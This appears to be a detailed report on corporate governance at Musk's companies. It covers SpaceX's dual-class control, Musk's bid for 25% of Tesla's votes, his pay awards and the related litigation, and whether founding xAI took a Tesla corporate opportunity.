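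Sonnenfeld and Tian also object to penalising founders who reduce their stake by giving to charity. Anthropic could become a test of this, because its seven co-founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, Lichtenberg reported, and the gifts would not reduce the votes of their jointly held share. Together they held roughly a tenth of the company when it filed its prospectus, so the gifts would leave them with about 2%. By Bebchuk and Kastiel's formula, a joint private benefit of $100 million would then outweigh their part of any company loss of up to $5 billion. People who give away most of their wealth may not be tempted by a profitable side deal, but they may still have strong views about how AI should develop, and they would bear little of the financial loss if acting on those views hurt the company.

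### Four objections to SpaceX's structure

Bebchuk and Kastiel, in *Even Musk Admirers Should Be Troubled by SpaceX’s Governance*, addressed investors who think Musk is the best person to run the company. In a fuller version published after the listing, they disclosed that Bebchuk had served as an expert in the Delaware lawsuit over Musk's pay at Tesla. SpaceX's share price fell by about 20% in the first seven weeks, but technology shares were falling generally, so the price cannot yet show whether Bebchuk and Kastiel are right.

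One objection is that Musk could make SpaceX more valuable and still take an unfair share of the gain, through huge pay awards or deals with his other companies. The usual reply is that buyers knew the terms. Chatman (2026) explains in *The SpaceX IPO and the New Frontier of Corporate Governance* that American securities law mainly requires companies to disclose risks and leaves investors free to accept a bad bargain. Mark Uyeda, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, advised investors who dislike SpaceX's governance not to buy, according to Governance Intelligence's *The week in GRC* (2026). That advice works for people who pick their own shares, but Chatman notes that pension and index funds may end up holding SpaceX even if they object to its terms.

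Another worry is that Musk may not always be the right leader. He could still have control at 84, or his heirs could. Sonnenfeld and Tian answer that among the ten best-performing dual-class companies of the past two decades, more than half had controllers who stayed for over 20 years, and all of those controllers did better after their first decade. But they picked those companies for their success, which leaves out controllers who stayed too long and ruined their companies. Bebchuk and Kastiel doubt that a failing founder would step aside, because the founder may not recognise the problem and other shareholders would bear most of the cost of the founder staying. They point to Sumner Redstone, who kept control of the media company Viacom into his nineties, when he reportedly could not speak or write clearly.

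Their third objection is that Musk could sell most of his stake and keep control. He has agreed not to sell for 366 days after the offering, according to the Council of Institutional Investors' *Corporate Governance Provisions in the Proposed Initial Public Offering* (2026), a letter to SpaceX's board, but he could sell after that.

Finally, Musk doesn't have to spend any particular amount of time on SpaceX. Bebchuk and Kastiel recall that he spent long periods away from Tesla while he bought Twitter and later worked for the US government. Aniket Shah of the investment bank Jefferies gives the best available reply in Marsh (2026), *Jefferies analyst calls out ‘simple-minded’ criticism of SpaceX’s governance*. He argues that investors who insisted on conventional governance would have missed Tesla, whose shares had risen by roughly 27,000% since 2010. But Tesla had one vote per share during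 that time, so its shareholders had more power to respond to an absent chief executive than SpaceX's shareholders have.

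## Musk's demand for a quarter of Tesla's votes

Each Tesla share carries one vote, so Elon Musk can increase his voting power only by getting more shares. In January 2024 he owned about 13% of the company and said he wanted about 25%.

Musk wrote on X, his social network, that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics without about 25% of the votes (The Washington Times, 2024). He described that share as "enough to be influential, but not so much that I can't be overturned". Without it, he wrote, he would prefer to build products outside Tesla. He could already do so at xAI, which he had founded the year before.

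Musk chose 25% because shareholders could still override him if twice as many voted against him as for him, according to Jobs & Hire's *Elon Musk Pushing AI Advancements, Seeks 25% Voting Power* (2024). On an earnings call in July 2025, he said he worried that activist shareholders could easily oust him. He also said his control should not prevent the board from firing him if he went "crazy", Fortune (2025) reported. Discussing Tesla's humanoid robots on the next call, in October 2025, he said he would not feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had a strong influence over it, though he said he was not asking for control.

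### What 25% buys

Suppose one person holds 25 of a company's 100 votes, and 45 of the other 75 votes (60%) are cast. That makes 70 votes in total, so the person needs more than 35 to win. They therefore need just over 10 of the other 45 votes, or about 22%.

More generally, if the holder has a fraction *v* of all votes and a fraction *t* of the other shares vote, the holder wins with a fraction *f* of the others' votes when

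*f* > 1/2 − *v*/(2*t*(1 − *v*)).

| Holder's part of all votes | Needed if 60% of other shares vote | If 70% vote | If all vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| 20% | 29% | 32% | 38% |
| 25% | 22% | 26% | 33% |

Musk's two-to-one ratio is correct only if every shareholder votes. If holders of only 60% of the shares he did not own voted, his opponents would need about 3.5 of those votes for each one supporting him. Holders of roughly 70% of those shares voted on his pay in November 2025, going by the totals in Tesla's *Form 8-K* (2025). At that turnout, the ratio is nearly three to one, so a 25% stake would make him considerably harder to overrule than his explanation implied.

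Certain changes to Tesla's charter or bylaws need the support of two-thirds of all shares, according to Glass Lewis' *Proxy Paper* (2025), a report by a firm that advises institutional investors on how to vote. A holder with 25% of the shares can block such a change unless 89% of all the other shares support it, which is practically impossible when so many do not vote. In 2025 Tesla asked its shareholders to remove these requirements. More voted for the proposal than against it, but it failed because the votes in favour came to only 39% of all shares.

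Tesla also has a way to raise turnout among individual investors. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla (TSLA) wins SEC OK to auto-vote retail shares with board*, reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission had cleared a programme that automatically votes these investors' shares as the board recommends. In the example above, suppose the programme added five votes that would otherwise not have been cast. If the board agreed with the 25% holder, the holder would need only 17% of the original 45 votes. Those five votes would count against Musk if the board opposed him.

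### Why Tesla could not simply give him extra votes

Meta and SpaceX already had dual-class structures when they went public. Tesla listed on Nasdaq in 2010 with one vote per share, and Nasdaq restricts later changes. A listed company may not use a share issue or other corporate action to reduce existing shareholders' voting rights disproportionately, for example by creating a new class of shares with extra votes. Companies that already have such a class can generally issue more of it.

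Musk could buy more ordinary shares on the market, but at Tesla's mid-June 2026 share price, raising his stake to 25% would have cost about $73 billion. He had also reduced his voting power by selling shares, partly to pay for Twitter. He could also gain votes through his pay. When Tesla pays him in new ordinary shares, each carries only one vote, but his percentage of the votes rises and everyone else's falls.

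### The 2018 award and *Tornetta v. Musk*

In 2018 Tesla granted Musk options in 12 parts, or tranches. Each let him buy 1% of the company at a fixed price if Tesla reached targets for its market value and its business. Tesla had reached them all by early 2023, according to *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's 2018 Pay Package* (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, 2025). Musk had not yet used the options to buy the shares, so he could not vote them.

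Richard Tornetta, who owned nine Tesla shares, had challenged the award in Delaware. His case was partly a derivative suit, which a shareholder brings on the company's behalf. Musk was still waiting for the judgment when he demanded 25% of the votes. He wrote the same day that the case was why he had no new pay plan, according to The Express Tribune's *Musk wants 25% voting control at Tesla before fulfilling AI goal* (2024).

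Fifteen days later the court cancelled the award, whose maximum value Tesla had put at $55.8 billion. Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick found that Musk had controlled Tesla for the purposes of the award, although he owned only about 22% of its shares. She relied partly on his dominance as chief executive and his close ties to directors who were supposed to bargain with him. Because of that finding, Musk and the directors had to prove the award was fair to Tesla, and she ruled that they had not done so.

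Tesla's shareholders had approved the award in 2018, with 73% support among those who had no personal interest in it. McCormick gave that vote little weight because Tesla had not told shareholders enough about the directors' ties to Musk or how they had reached the deal. Shareholders voted again in June 2024, and about 72% of the votes not held by the Musk family supported the award. In December, McCormick refused to change her decision.

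The Delaware Supreme Court restored the award on 19 December 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Delaware Reinstates Musk’s Pay Package, Slashes $345 Million Fee Award* (2025) explains that the justices ruled on the narrowest of three possible grounds, that cancelling the award was the wrong remedy. Cancellation would have left Musk unpaid for six years of work. The court awarded Tornetta $1 in nominal damages (Bell, Kristy and Grasso, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Rescission*).

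The justices neither endorsed nor rejected McCormick's finding that Musk had controlled Tesla. They said they had "varying views" on liability, according to the law firm Morris James (2026). The finding remains a detailed account of how someone with 22% of the votes can dominate a board.

### Musk's stake in 2026

In August 2025, while the appeal was pending, Tesla granted Musk a substitute, an interim award of 96 million restricted shares described in Boardroom Alpha's *CEO Pay* (2025). Robyn Denholm, who chairs Tesla's board, and Kathleen Wilson-Thompson had worked on his pay as a special committee, a group of directors without a conflict of interest. Musk forfeited the interim shares in April 2026 because the court had restored the older award.

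He then exercised all of his 2018 options on 16 June 2026. They covered 304 million shares at $23.34 each, and the market price that day was $404.66, according to Electrek's *Elon Musk gets a $116 billion Tesla payday* (2026). He received 286 million shares. The other 17.5 million were worth $7.1 billion, which matches the total exercise price, so he evidently paid in shares rather than cash.

Musk's *Schedule 13G* (2026), a disclosure form for large shareholders, puts his stake at 699.6 million shares, or 19.9%, after that exchange. This stake includes the 286 million new shares, which he can already vote but must stay in service at Tesla to keep. Without them he would have about 12.8% of the votes, so the restored award provides more than a third of his current voting power. The 19.9% excludes another 424 million shares that he has not yet earned.

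### The award of November 2025

Those 424 million shares come from an award that Tesla granted in September 2025 and its shareholders approved two months later. The award equals 12% of Tesla's shares by the count the company used, and is divided into 12 tranches of 1% each. The pay consultancy Meridian (2025) valued the shares at about $141.5 billion on the grant date. Tesla's preliminary accounting estimate was $87.75 billion.

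To earn a tranche, Musk needs one market-value target and one operational target. The first market-value target is $2 trillion. Each of the next nine is $500 billion higher, up to $6.5 trillion, and the last two are $7.5 trillion and $8.5 trillion. Tesla's average value must stay above the target for both six months and 30 days. Musk can match any of these operational targets with any market value:

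- Tesla has delivered 20 million vehicles, or one million robots.
- It has 10 million active subscriptions to its driver-assistance software, or one million robotaxis in commercial use.
- Its adjusted profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other costs reaches $50 billion over four quarters. Seven further profit targets rise to $400 billion, a level it must reach in three separate periods.

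Musk can vote the shares in a tranche as soon as he earns it, but they do not become fully his until seven and a half or ten years after the grant. He must also remain chief executive or hold another senior post that the disinterested directors approve. To earn the last two tranches, he must produce a succession plan for the chief executive.

Until Musk earns a tranche of shares, Tesla's corporate secretary votes those shares for and against each proposal in the same proportions as the other votes. This doesn't change the result when a proposal needs only a majority of votes cast. It can change the result when a proposal needs half of all shares, because the secretary always votes the unearned shares, while many other shareholders don't vote. Suppose Musk votes his 19.9% for such a proposal and holders of 60% of the other shares vote. He would need about 58% of those holders' votes, compared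 with 63% if Tesla had never issued the unearned shares.

Based on the June 2026 share count, earning seven tranches would raise Musk's share of the votes to 25.1%, and all twelve would raise it to 28.5%. The seventh requires a market value of $5 trillion, and Tesla was worth about $1.6 trillion at the June price, counting the unearned shares. He could later fall below 25% because, when the shares become his, Tesla will deduct enough of them to cover their value on the grant date, unless he pays that amount in cash.

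Two exceptions could make the award easier to earn. If events outside Tesla's control seriously hinder one of the robot, robotaxi or software goals, Musk may be able to earn a tranche on market value alone after the third year. If control of Tesla changes, only market value counts. The second exception could matter if Tesla merges with SpaceX. Special committees at both companies began to explore a merger in October 2026, according to *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* (Dow, 2026).

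Shareholders cast 1,892 million votes for the award and 565 million against, so 77% of those votes were in favour. Musk's own votes did not decide the result. Even if he voted all his shares, including the interim ones, about 71% of the remaining votes supported the award.

### The board's case and the objections

Denholm told shareholders in a letter that the board had considered what Tesla would look like without Musk. She wrote that companies were racing to bring AI to market and that Tesla "could not risk losing the best leader in the industry". In a press interview that Tesla filed with the regulator, she said the award had more to do with voting influence than money. She added that Musk would get nothing if he missed the targets.

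The timing of the votes supports her account of the award's purpose. If Musk earned a tranche in 2028, he could vote those shares about five years before he owned them outright. Tesla could have withheld the votes until he owned the shares if it had only wanted to pay him for results and keep him at the company.

The two large proxy advisers, Glass Lewis and Institutional Shareholder Services, both opposed the award. Glass Lewis called it "excessively dilutive", and Institutional Shareholder Services objected to its size and design. Norway's oil fund, which owned about 1.1% of Tesla, voted against it, citing its size, dilution and Tesla's dependence on one person. New Mexico's public pension funds own Tesla shares, and the state's treasurer, Laura Montoya, argued that Musk had already badly damaged the company.

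If Musk earns the full award, an investor who owned 1% of Tesla before it will own about 0.89%. Tesla has a fairly strong answer to the financial objection to this dilution, because Musk earns the full award only if the company's market value reaches $8.5 trillion, and the investor's smaller stake would then be worth far more than the present one. But the investor would still have a smaller share of the votes. A shareholder could reasonably think the pay was good value and still object to the shift in power.

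The targets also vary in difficulty. Tesla could reach the target of 20 million vehicles by selling an average of about 1.2 million a year through 2035, about a third fewer than the 1.85 million it made in 2023. Musk would earn nothing for meeting that target unless Tesla's market value also reached at least $2 trillion, so the award depends heavily on investors' expectations for Tesla's AI and robots, even when the target concerns cars.

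Tesla responded to the proxy advisers in an article on X that urged shareholders to "take back your vote". It was appealing to investors who let advisers guide their votes. Its complaint about advisers has some merit where a fund follows one automatically, but it doesn't address the concern about dilution, and the Norwegian fund gave its own reasons.

### Safeguard or bargaining threat

Musk's January 2024 post was a bargaining threat: he wanted about a quarter of Tesla's votes and said he would otherwise build products elsewhere. Governance experts told BusinessLIVE (2024) that the warning could breach his duties as chief executive. Withholding a promising line of business until the company grants more votes is hard to reconcile with a chief executive's duty of loyalty. The board later justified his pay award by citing the risk of losing him, so the threat probably strengthened his position.

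Musk's demand can be defended as a safeguard. Tesla may build millions of capable robots, and a hostile buyer or a group of activists could then take control of them. A 25% stake for Musk would make that harder but still let other shareholders remove him, at least if opposition to him were very broad. Someone who thinks Musk would handle the robots more carefully than his likely successors has a reason to support his demand.

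But Tesla was already difficult to take over. Its directors serve three-year terms that end in different years. According to Glass Lewis' report, calling a special meeting takes half of the votes, and shareholders can act without a meeting only if they all agree. Musk's fear of a quick ouster by activists therefore seems exaggerated, though a patient campaign could succeed. In November 2025, about 54% of the votes on a shareholder proposal supported electing every director annually, which would make such a campaign faster.

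A safeguard for AI should also restrain Musk if he makes a dangerous decision, but giving him more votes would make him harder to restrain. If 70% of the shares he doesn't hold were voted, he would need the support of 39% of those votes to win with a 13% stake, but only 26% with a 25% stake. One of the award's targets is the delivery of a million robots, but none concerns safety testing, how the robots are used or who may buy them.

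Musk's conduct since then also casts doubt on the safeguard argument. He said he wanted 25% before he made Tesla a leader in AI and robotics, but under the award he reaches 25% only after Tesla has made enormous progress. He accepted those terms, and Tesla kept developing its robots while he held less than 20%. If he had believed it was unsafe to build them without a quarter of the votes, he would have had reason to insist on getting the votes first.

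Musk's control of SpaceX is even harder to reconcile with his stated principle that he should not have so much power at Tesla that nobody could overturn him. He took SpaceX public with about 82% of the votes and a charter under which its board cannot dismiss him. He already controlled SpaceX when it bought xAI, but he could have accepted a limit like Tesla's before selling shares to the public.

The demand was probably both a negotiating move and a sincere attempt to secure Musk's influence over Tesla's AI. It was mainly a safeguard against others removing him, and its value to anyone else depends on how far they trust him. Tesla got less in return than the original threat might suggest. Its summary of the award for shareholders lists no minimum time he must spend on Tesla and no condition that he stop building AI elsewhere.

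## Building AI in a private company beside Tesla

Musk founded xAI, a separate AI company, in Nevada in March 2023 and became its chief executive while keeping the same job at Tesla. Ten months later, in January 2024, he asked for a quarter of Tesla's votes.

xAI began as a benefit corporation, Nevada's version of the public benefit corporation. It gave up that status by May 2024, so its directors no longer had to weigh a public purpose against profit. Musk controlled the company before and after the change. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) treats xAI's later mergers, first with X and then with SpaceX, as deals between companies under common control.

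An investor with 1% of Tesla has a 1% claim on any AI that Tesla builds, but had no claim or vote at xAI, which sold shares only to investors it accepted. Musk could decide at both companies which engineers to hire and how many chips to order. A decision that favoured xAI might harm Tesla, and Tesla's shareholders would often have no way to find out.

There are ordinary business reasons for a separate company. A start-up can offer engineers shares that may multiply in value, and its backers may accept years of losses that a carmaker's shareholders would not. The legal difficulty is that Tesla's own chief executive decided that this AI business should not belong to Tesla.

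### When an opportunity belongs to the company

A corporate opportunity is a business chance that belongs to the company, which its directors and officers may not take for themselves. The rule is part of their duty of loyalty. Most of the tests come from two Delaware Supreme Court cases.

*Guth v. Loft* (1939) concerned Charles Guth, the president of Loft, a candy maker whose shops also sold soft drinks. When Pepsi-Cola's owner went bankrupt, Guth took the chance to acquire the recipe and trademark for himself, then built up the business with Loft's money, plant and staff. The court made him hand over the Pepsi shares to Loft. It reasoned that an opportunity falls within a company's line of business if the company has the knowledge, experience and ability to pursue it, and the opportunity fits naturally with what the company does and could reasonably hope to do. A company can therefore have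 a claim to a business it has not yet entered.

*Broz v. Cellular Information Systems* (1996) went the other way. Robert Broz owned one mobile-phone company and was a director of another, Cellular Information Systems. He bought a licence to serve part of rural Michigan for the company he owned. Cellular Information Systems had recently come out of bankruptcy and was selling licences, and the seller had not offered it this one. The court found that Broz had done nothing wrong. It asked four questions:

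- Could the company afford the opportunity?
- Was it in the company's line of business?
- Did the company have an interest in it, or a reasonable expectation of getting it?
- Would taking it put the director in conflict with their duties to the company?

No single factor decides a case. A court also considers whether the opportunity came to the director personally and whether the director used company resources to pursue it. Directors do not have to offer the opportunity to the board first, but they are usually safe from liability if they offer it and the board turns it down.

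### Applying the tests to xAI

Tesla could probably have afforded to start xAI, since it had about $22 billion in cash and short-term investments in March 2023. Musk had raised $6 billion for xAI by June 2024, according to National Technology News' *Musk faces Tesla shareholder lawsuit over alleged AI company diversion*. A court would mainly look at what Tesla could have done when Musk took the opportunity, even though frontier AI later became far more expensive and Tesla's shareholders might have refused to pay for it.

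The line-of-business test is harder to apply. Musk's best defence is that xAI set out to build a chatbot trained largely on text, while Tesla's AI steers cars and robots, and Tesla had never sold a language model. But Tesla already employed AI researchers and ran large computing clusters, which gave it much of the knowledge and ability that *Guth* requires. Musk also told investors in April 2024 to think of Tesla as an AI or robotics company.

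Musk's warning that he would build products elsewhere unless he had 25% of Tesla's votes also weakens this defence, because it implies that Tesla could have built them. Quartz reported that investors quoted his post in their complaint. The post is useful evidence, but Musk wrote it ten months after he founded xAI and may have had other products in mind.

Tesla's claim looks weakest on interest or expectation. Nobody offered Tesla an AI laboratory in 2023, and it had no pending deal, such as a licence or an acquisition, for Musk to take over. In a court filing, Musk argued that the investors had failed to show that Tesla had "any legitimate interest" in the opportunity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Moves to Exit 11th-Hour Delaware Lawsuit by Tesla Investors*. The investors pointed to his earlier, failed attempt to merge Tesla with OpenAI. This suggests he once thought Tesla was a suitable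 place for general AI research, but a failed merger doesn't give Tesla a claim to every later AI venture.

The conflict test favours Tesla because Tesla and xAI needed the same scarce engineers and chips, and Musk decided what each company would get. If he also used Tesla's resources to build xAI, his position would be closer to Guth's than to Broz's.

A court could reasonably decide either way on whether xAI itself belonged to Tesla. Claims about particular engineers, chips or data are easier to make, because Tesla would only have to show that Musk gave away something Tesla already had, not that it was entitled to a chatbot business.

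### What moved between the companies

The shareholders who sued counted at least 11 Tesla employees who had left for xAI by June 2024. A chief executive normally tries to keep good engineers, so Musk would have had a conflict of interest whenever xAI wanted to recruit one of Tesla's. Some of those who left might otherwise have gone to a rival, in which case xAI's hiring did Tesla little harm.

The complaint also alleged that Musk redirected Nvidia chips intended for Tesla to xAI and X. The harm to Tesla depends on whether it could have used the chips. If it had a data centre ready for them, the delay would have slowed the training of its driving software while such chips were hard to buy. Otherwise, it might have lost little, provided it got replacements in time.

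Data is a different kind of asset because xAI could copy Tesla's data without taking it away from Tesla. The shareholders alleged that Musk had used the data to develop xAI's software and hardware. If he did, Tesla may have lost the fee it could have charged for the data and any advantage from being the only company that had it.

Other dealings went through the companies' accounts. Tesla's *Form 10-K/A*, filed in spring 2026, lists these dealings with Musk's AI and rocket companies:

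| Dealings in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Tesla's revenue from xAI, mainly for Megapack batteries | $430.1 million |
| Tesla's revenue from SpaceX, mainly for vehicles | $143.3 million |
| Tesla's costs under its agreements with xAI | $4.0 million |
| Tesla's advertising on X | $3.3 million |
| Tesla's income from consulting and support for xAI | $0.3 million |

Megapacks are container-sized batteries that can steady a data centre's power supply. Morningstar's *What happens if Tesla and SpaceX merge?* puts SpaceX's 2025 purchases of them, including xAI's, at $506 million. Tesla's number differs, possibly because a buyer can record a purchase before the seller records the revenue. By either figure, xAI was a good customer for Tesla's batteries.

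Tesla also began putting xAI's Grok chatbot in its cars in July 2025. Tesla paid xAI at most $4.0 million that year under all their agreements. The arrangement gave xAI access to Tesla's drivers and made Tesla dependent on another of Musk's companies for a kind of AI it might have built itself.

Tesla's audit committee must approve any deal above $120,000 between Tesla and its managers or controllers, or their other companies. These deals are called related-party transactions. The committee considers, among other things, whether the terms are at least as good for Tesla as those an unrelated party would offer.

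This check works reasonably well for batteries, which have other buyers and a market price. It is much less useful when Musk decides which company should pursue a new idea. If he has the idea at Tesla and pursues it at xAI, the companies have made no transaction, so the committee has nothing to approve.

In April 2026 the committee's members were Robyn Denholm, Joe Gebbia, Jack Hartung and James Murdoch. All but Hartung, who joined the board in 2025, were defendants in the lawsuits over xAI. Tesla's board considers them independent, but a director accused of letting Musk divert business to xAI has some interest in showing that Tesla profits from dealing with it.

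### The Delaware lawsuits

Tesla shareholders filed two derivative suits over xAI in the Delaware Court of Chancery just before the company moved its incorporation to Texas. Rhode Island's public pension fund sued on 10 June 2024. The Cleveland Bakers and Teamsters Pension Fund and two individual investors followed on 13 June, hours before shareholders approved the move. A third suit, from investor Michael Perry, concerned Musk's sales of Tesla shares.

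The Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re Tesla, Inc. Derivative Litigation* (2026) summarises the claims. Rhode Island's fund accused Musk of usurping a corporate opportunity by founding xAI and of hiring Tesla employees to work for Twitter and xAI. The Cleveland fund sued over the founding of xAI and the transfers of staff, chips and data. Both funds also accused Tesla's directors of failing to supervise him.

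Chancellor McCormick, who had cancelled Musk's 2018 pay award, originally had the cases. Lawyers for Musk and Tesla accused her of bias, and she reassigned the cases by drawing Scrabble tiles from a bag, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Beats Lawsuits Filed in Delaware Just Before Texas Move* (2026). The cases went to Vice Chancellor Bonnie David, who dismissed all three on 13 April 2026.

David enforced a new Tesla bylaw, approved along with the move, that sends derivative suits to Texas courts. She did not decide whether Musk had done anything wrong. The investors argued that Tesla's old bylaw, which sent such suits to Delaware courts, should apply because it was still in force when they sued. David answered that shareholders have no permanent right to a particular court. Tesla had also announced the new bylaw in April 2024, before any of the suits, and the defendants had not yet appeared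 in court when it took effect.

She relied heavily on Tesla's shareholders having chosen Texas. Holders of 63% of all shares voted for the move. Even if that included Musk's roughly 13%, about 57% of the remaining shares supported it, so he didn't impose it on the other shareholders. But those who voted for it may have been thinking about taxes, Musk's pay or Tesla's future in Texas, rather than two lawsuits that had barely begun.

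Tesla's move to Texas may affect procedure more than the legal tests. Tesla conceded that Delaware law governs the merits of claims about conduct before the move, so a Texas court would still have to apply *Guth* and *Broz* to xAI's founding. But Texas has made such suits harder to bring. On 13 May 2026 the investors asked the Delaware Supreme Court to revive their cases (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Investors Look to Revive Final Delaware Cases Against Musk*, 2026).

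If the plaintiffs eventually win, the remedy could be very large. They want a court to order Musk to divest his stake in xAI, according to ClubAlfa, but that stake has since become SpaceX stock. A court could still work out how much of his SpaceX holding came from xAI, because xAI's shareholders received a fixed 0.1433 SpaceX shares for each xAI share. However, it would have to unwind part of a merger that also affected many other investors.

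### Tesla's $2 billion investment

In November 2025 Tesla's shareholders voted on an advisory proposal for the company to invest in xAI. The board made no recommendation. There were about 1,059 million votes for the investment, 916 million against and 473 million abstentions. Excluding abstentions, 54% of votes were in favour. Tesla's rules count abstentions as votes against, which reduced support to 43%, so the proposal failed.

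Musk's own votes make the result harder to interpret. He held about 413 million ordinary shares, not counting those from his interim award. If he voted them for the investment, only about 41% of the other votes for or against supported it. Because the investment was in Musk's private company, the vote would have been more informative if Tesla had also published a count without his shares.

The board was free to act whatever the result. On 16 January 2026, Tesla agreed to invest about $2 billion in xAI's preferred shares. SpaceX bought xAI less than three weeks later, and Tesla's right to those shares became a right to ordinary Class A shares in SpaceX. Tesla completed the investment on 12 March.

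Tesla had agreed to invest in xAI but ended up with a small stake in SpaceX, the much larger rocket company that acquired it. Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires xAI* reported merger terms that valued xAI at $250 billion and SpaceX at $1 trillion, or about $527 per SpaceX share. At that price, $2 billion bought about 3.8 million shares, which became about 19 million after SpaceX's five-for-one stock split in May.

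This gave Tesla about 0.15% of SpaceX's shares and 0.03% of its votes. The same $2 billion would have been a stake of about 0.8% in xAI alone. Tesla also lost the priority that preferred shareholders normally have over ordinary ones if a company fails. In return, it got stock that it could eventually sell on an exchange. At the June offering price of $135, the holding was worth about $2.6 billion, a paper gain of more than 25%.

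The investment may have been profitable, but it did almost nothing to settle the conflict over where Musk builds AI. If a project that would have earned Tesla $1 billion goes to SpaceX and earns the same there, Tesla's holding entitles it to about $1.5 million of the profit. With 0.03% of the votes, Tesla also has no meaningful say in what xAI does.

### Macrohard and Terafab

In a post on 11 March 2026, which Teslarati (2026) reproduced, Musk described a joint project called Macrohard, or Digital Optimus, as part of Tesla's investment agreement with xAI. It is meant to be an AI agent that operates a computer the way an office worker does. Grok would direct the work, and Tesla's AI would process the most recent five seconds of activity and carry out the next steps.

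The project weakens the defence that Tesla and xAI work on different kinds of AI. If Tesla's software can supply half of an office agent, general AI looks closer to Tesla's business than that defence implies. But the project is only indirect evidence about xAI's founding, because the technology had changed a lot in three years.

Terafab is a plan to make AI chips. Musk has argued that existing suppliers, including Samsung and TSMC, cannot meet his companies' future needs. The plan calls for two factories, each making one chip design, according to S&P Global. One would make chips for Tesla's cars and its Optimus robots, and the other for SpaceX's data centres in space. Intel is a partner in the project.

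Separate factories would make it easier to see who benefits from which spending, but Tesla and SpaceX don't seem to be dividing the work that clearly. Blockport's *Tesla Raises 2026 Capex to $25B; Shares Fall on SpaceX Talk* reports that Musk told investors SpaceX would handle the first phase of a scaled-up Terafab, and that any deal would need approval from both boards. In July 2026 Tesla reported progress on construction and equipment purchases for a Terafab plant in Austin. S&P Global reported that when Musk was asked about a merger at the time, he said there was "more and more overlap, especially with Terafab".

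SpaceX warned in its prospectus in May that the companies had not finalised terms for either project, and that neither Tesla nor Intel had to stay involved, according to Electrek (2026). Yet two months earlier, Musk had described Macrohard as part of an investment agreement. That agreement may have included only a general promise to work together, leaving ownership, costs and revenue to be settled later.

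Leaving the terms open is risky for whichever company spends first. Suppose Tesla buys $5 billion of equipment that is useful only if SpaceX supplies a design or takes some of the chips. SpaceX could then demand better terms, because Tesla would lose most of that money by walking away. Unrelated companies usually protect themselves by signing a contract before they build. Tesla and SpaceX have less protection, because Musk runs both and may want the project to go ahead whichever company gets the better deal.

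Approval from both boards is also a limited check on Musk, because he can replace most of SpaceX's directors by written consent. Only Tesla's board can refuse him without the immediate threat of being replaced.

### SpaceX's permission to compete

SpaceX's charter "renounces certain corporate opportunities" that may come to Musk, so he has no duty to bring them to SpaceX first. He and his affiliates may also own businesses that compete with SpaceX. The waiver also covers certain other directors.

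Both Texas and Delaware allow such waivers. They make sense for venture capitalists, who may sit on the boards of ten young companies and could hardly function if each company had a claim to every deal they saw. The argument is weaker for a chief executive, who knows the company's plans in detail and whose full attention shareholders might expect. SpaceX's investors have weaker grounds for complaint, however, because the prospectus disclosed the waiver before they bought shares.

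The waiver leaves Tesla's shareholders with a stronger legal claim than SpaceX's when Musk decides where AI work should go:

| What Musk does | A Tesla shareholder | A SpaceX shareholder |
|---|---|---|
| Starts an AI project at another company | Can argue that he took Tesla's opportunity | Has no claim if the waiver covers it |
| Moves staff, chips or data to another of his companies | Can argue that he misused Tesla's assets | Can probably make the same argument, since the waiver concerns opportunities |
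| Makes an unfair deal between the two companies | Can challenge the deal and the directors who approved it | Can challenge it too |
| Spends most of his time elsewhere | Can complain or vote against directors | Can complain or sell |

This kind of claim belongs to the company, so any money recovered goes to the company rather than to the shareholder who sued. State law and company bylaws also restrict who may sue, and SpaceX requires a 3% stake. For most investors in either company, the right in the table helps only if a very large shareholder uses it.

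A decision in Tesla's favour could hurt SpaceX shareholders, and the waiver would make it hard for them to object. But Musk's own finances mostly give him reason to favour SpaceX. In June 2026 he held about 19.9% of Tesla and 46% of SpaceX, counting restricted shares in both. If he moves a project worth $1 billion from Tesla to SpaceX and its value stays the same, he loses $199 million through Tesla and gains $460 million through SpaceX, while Tesla's other shareholders lose $801 million.

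More generally, suppose he owns a fraction *t* of Tesla and *x* of SpaceX, and a project would be worth *V* at Tesla and *W* at SpaceX. He is better off putting it in SpaceX if

*xW* > *tV*, which is the same as *W* > (*t*/*x*)*V*.

With his June stakes, *t*/*x* is about 0.43, so he would profit from placing a project in SpaceX even if it were worth less than half as much there as at Tesla. If he counted only the shares he fully owned, the ratio would be about 0.32.

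Tesla's 2025 award weakens this incentive, because an AI project could be worth billions of dollars more to Musk at Tesla if it helped the company reach the award's targets. If he earned the whole award, his stake would rise to 28.5% and the threshold to about 0.62. He would still have a financial reason to favour SpaceX in a close case, and he has far more control there.

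## Combining X, xAI, SpaceX and Tesla

A merger can end a conflict between two of Musk's companies by giving them the same shareholders. Musk has combined his businesses this way twice since he founded xAI, when xAI bought X in March 2025 and when SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. A third merger, between SpaceX and Tesla, would have put Grok, Tesla's robots and the companies' chip plans under one board, but the two companies ended their talks on 7 December 2026.

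### How an all-share merger works

In an all-share merger, the buyer pays with its own new shares. The exchange ratio is the number of new shares the buyer gives for each share in the target. If the buyer's shares are worth $100 each and the two sides value the target's at $25, the ratio is 0.25. The boards negotiate the ratio, and the target's shareholders normally vote on the merger. Nasdaq generally requires a vote of the buyer's shareholders too if the new shares equal at least 20% of its existing shares.

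When the companies are unrelated, each board wants the best ratio for its own side. A person who controls both companies may prefer one side to do badly. Suppose they own a fraction *a* of the buyer and *b* of the target, and the ratio is too generous to the target by an amount *L*. They lose *aL* as a shareholder of the buyer and gain *bL* as a shareholder of the target, so their net gain is

(*b* − *a*)*L*.

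A shareholder in both companies profits from a high price if they own a larger percentage of the target, and from a low price if they own a larger percentage of the buyer. Musk owned about 46% of SpaceX and 20% of Tesla in June 2026, so he would lose about $2.6 billion overall if SpaceX overpaid for Tesla by $10 billion.

The buyer also decides how many votes its new shares carry. A shareholder in the target company who had one vote per share may receive shares in a company where someone else has ten votes per share.

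### xAI buys X, then SpaceX buys xAI

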